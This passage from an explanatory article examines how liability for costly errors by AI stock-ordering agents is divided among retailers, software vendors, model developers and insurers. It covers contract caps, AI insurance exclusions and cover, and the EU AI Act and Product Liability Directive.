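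That is a full year's revenue from the service. A large vendor might survive paying it, but a smaller one might fail, and its customers would then not receive even the capped amount. Buyers comparing contracts should therefore consider how much each vendor could afford to pay as well as how much it promises.

The vendor may have little chance of recovering the loss from the developer of its base model. Oracle's *Global Customer Support Separate Third Party AI Terms* includes a licence for Meta's Llama models, under which the output again comes "as is" and the user assumes the risk. Oracle attaches this licence to its customer support, not its planning products, but it shows how each company in the chain can pass the risk to the next.

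### What insurance covers

A company's usual insurance policies are unlikely to cover a mistaken order. General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone or damages their property, not when it loses money by ordering too much milk. Property and business interruption policies usually require physical damage, such as damage from a fire. The vendor may have professional liability insurance, but that generally pays only what the vendor legally owes, so the contract's cap on the vendor's liability also limits the insurance payment.

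Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that could apply to almost any use of AI. Each insurer decides whether to use these exclusions, so two companies with similar policies may have different cover. A chain that renews its insurance after introducing agents needs to read the new wording.

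Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Such policies typically pay when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. This suits an unnoticed drop in quality, for example if an agent that used to read 99% of supplier emails correctly now reads only 90%. It is less suited to a rare disaster, because an agent that still reads 99% correctly may meet the standard even if one of its mistakes costs $5 million.

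Shared faults are hard to insure because they can cause losses for many users at once, which is also why they are hard on vendors. An insurer that sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 users of one model could have to pay $1 billion in a single year. It can charge more, cap its total payment for any one event, or limit how many users of the same model it insures. A chain that chooses an unusual model may then find insurance easier to get, even if the popular model is more reliable.

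### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, but an agent that orders stock isn't normally one. The category covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, as well as a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Ordinary replenishment, stock transfers and freight booking aren't on the list. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but it did not propose extending them to supply chain planning.

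Warehouse software can count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that assign tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. An agent that moves three people from packing to unloading because a truck has arrived probably falls outside the list, but one that chooses the three slowest packers probably doesn't. A company could therefore buy a single platform in which one agent is high-risk and the rest are not.

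Even where the Act applies, it regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't give a retailer a right to compensation from its vendor. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence, but only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or for damage to property used only for professional purposes. The directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. If a faulty agent left chicken in an unrefrigerated warehouse and a shopper became ill, the shopper might have a claim against the software's developer, but the chain could not use the directive to recover the price of the chicken.

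### Why the customer carries the risk

The vendors' terms are defensible. The customer decides how much authority an agent has, sets the caps and supplies the data. Oracle's main contract makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of that data. A vendor can't tell whether a lead time of seven days is right or whether the customer has planned a promotion. If the vendor had to pay for every surplus, a customer could remove the agent's guardrails and leave the vendor with the bill. The vendor would also have to charge careful customers more to cover losses caused by careless ones.

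This works well for mistakes in the customer's own settings but much less well for faults in the model. The chain can't inspect the model's training or the vendor's instructions, and UNCITRAL's guide accepts that such information may be unavailable when a third party runs the system. SAP reserves the right to add, remove or exchange AI models at any time, at its sole discretion. If it exchanged the model after the chain had tested an agent for three months, the chain could be responsible for the output of a model it had never tested.

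Vendors take on some of the work of overseeing their AI. Oracle promises to review its AI systems for accuracy and human control before release, and again after a material change. Blue Yonder's *Responsible AI* sets out an aim to align automation, oversight and safeguards, but it is a statement of principles, not a contract term. Neither requires the vendor to pay for losses from a wrong order, such as spoiled milk.

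A fairer contract would divide the loss by its cause. The chain would pay if it entered the wrong lead time or removed a cap, and the vendor would pay, up to a higher limit, if its update multiplied the orders. Applying this clause would require logs of the model version, inputs and settings behind each order, and the chain would need access to them after a dispute began. The chain would also need notice before the vendor changed the model, with enough time to repeat its tests or turn approval back on.
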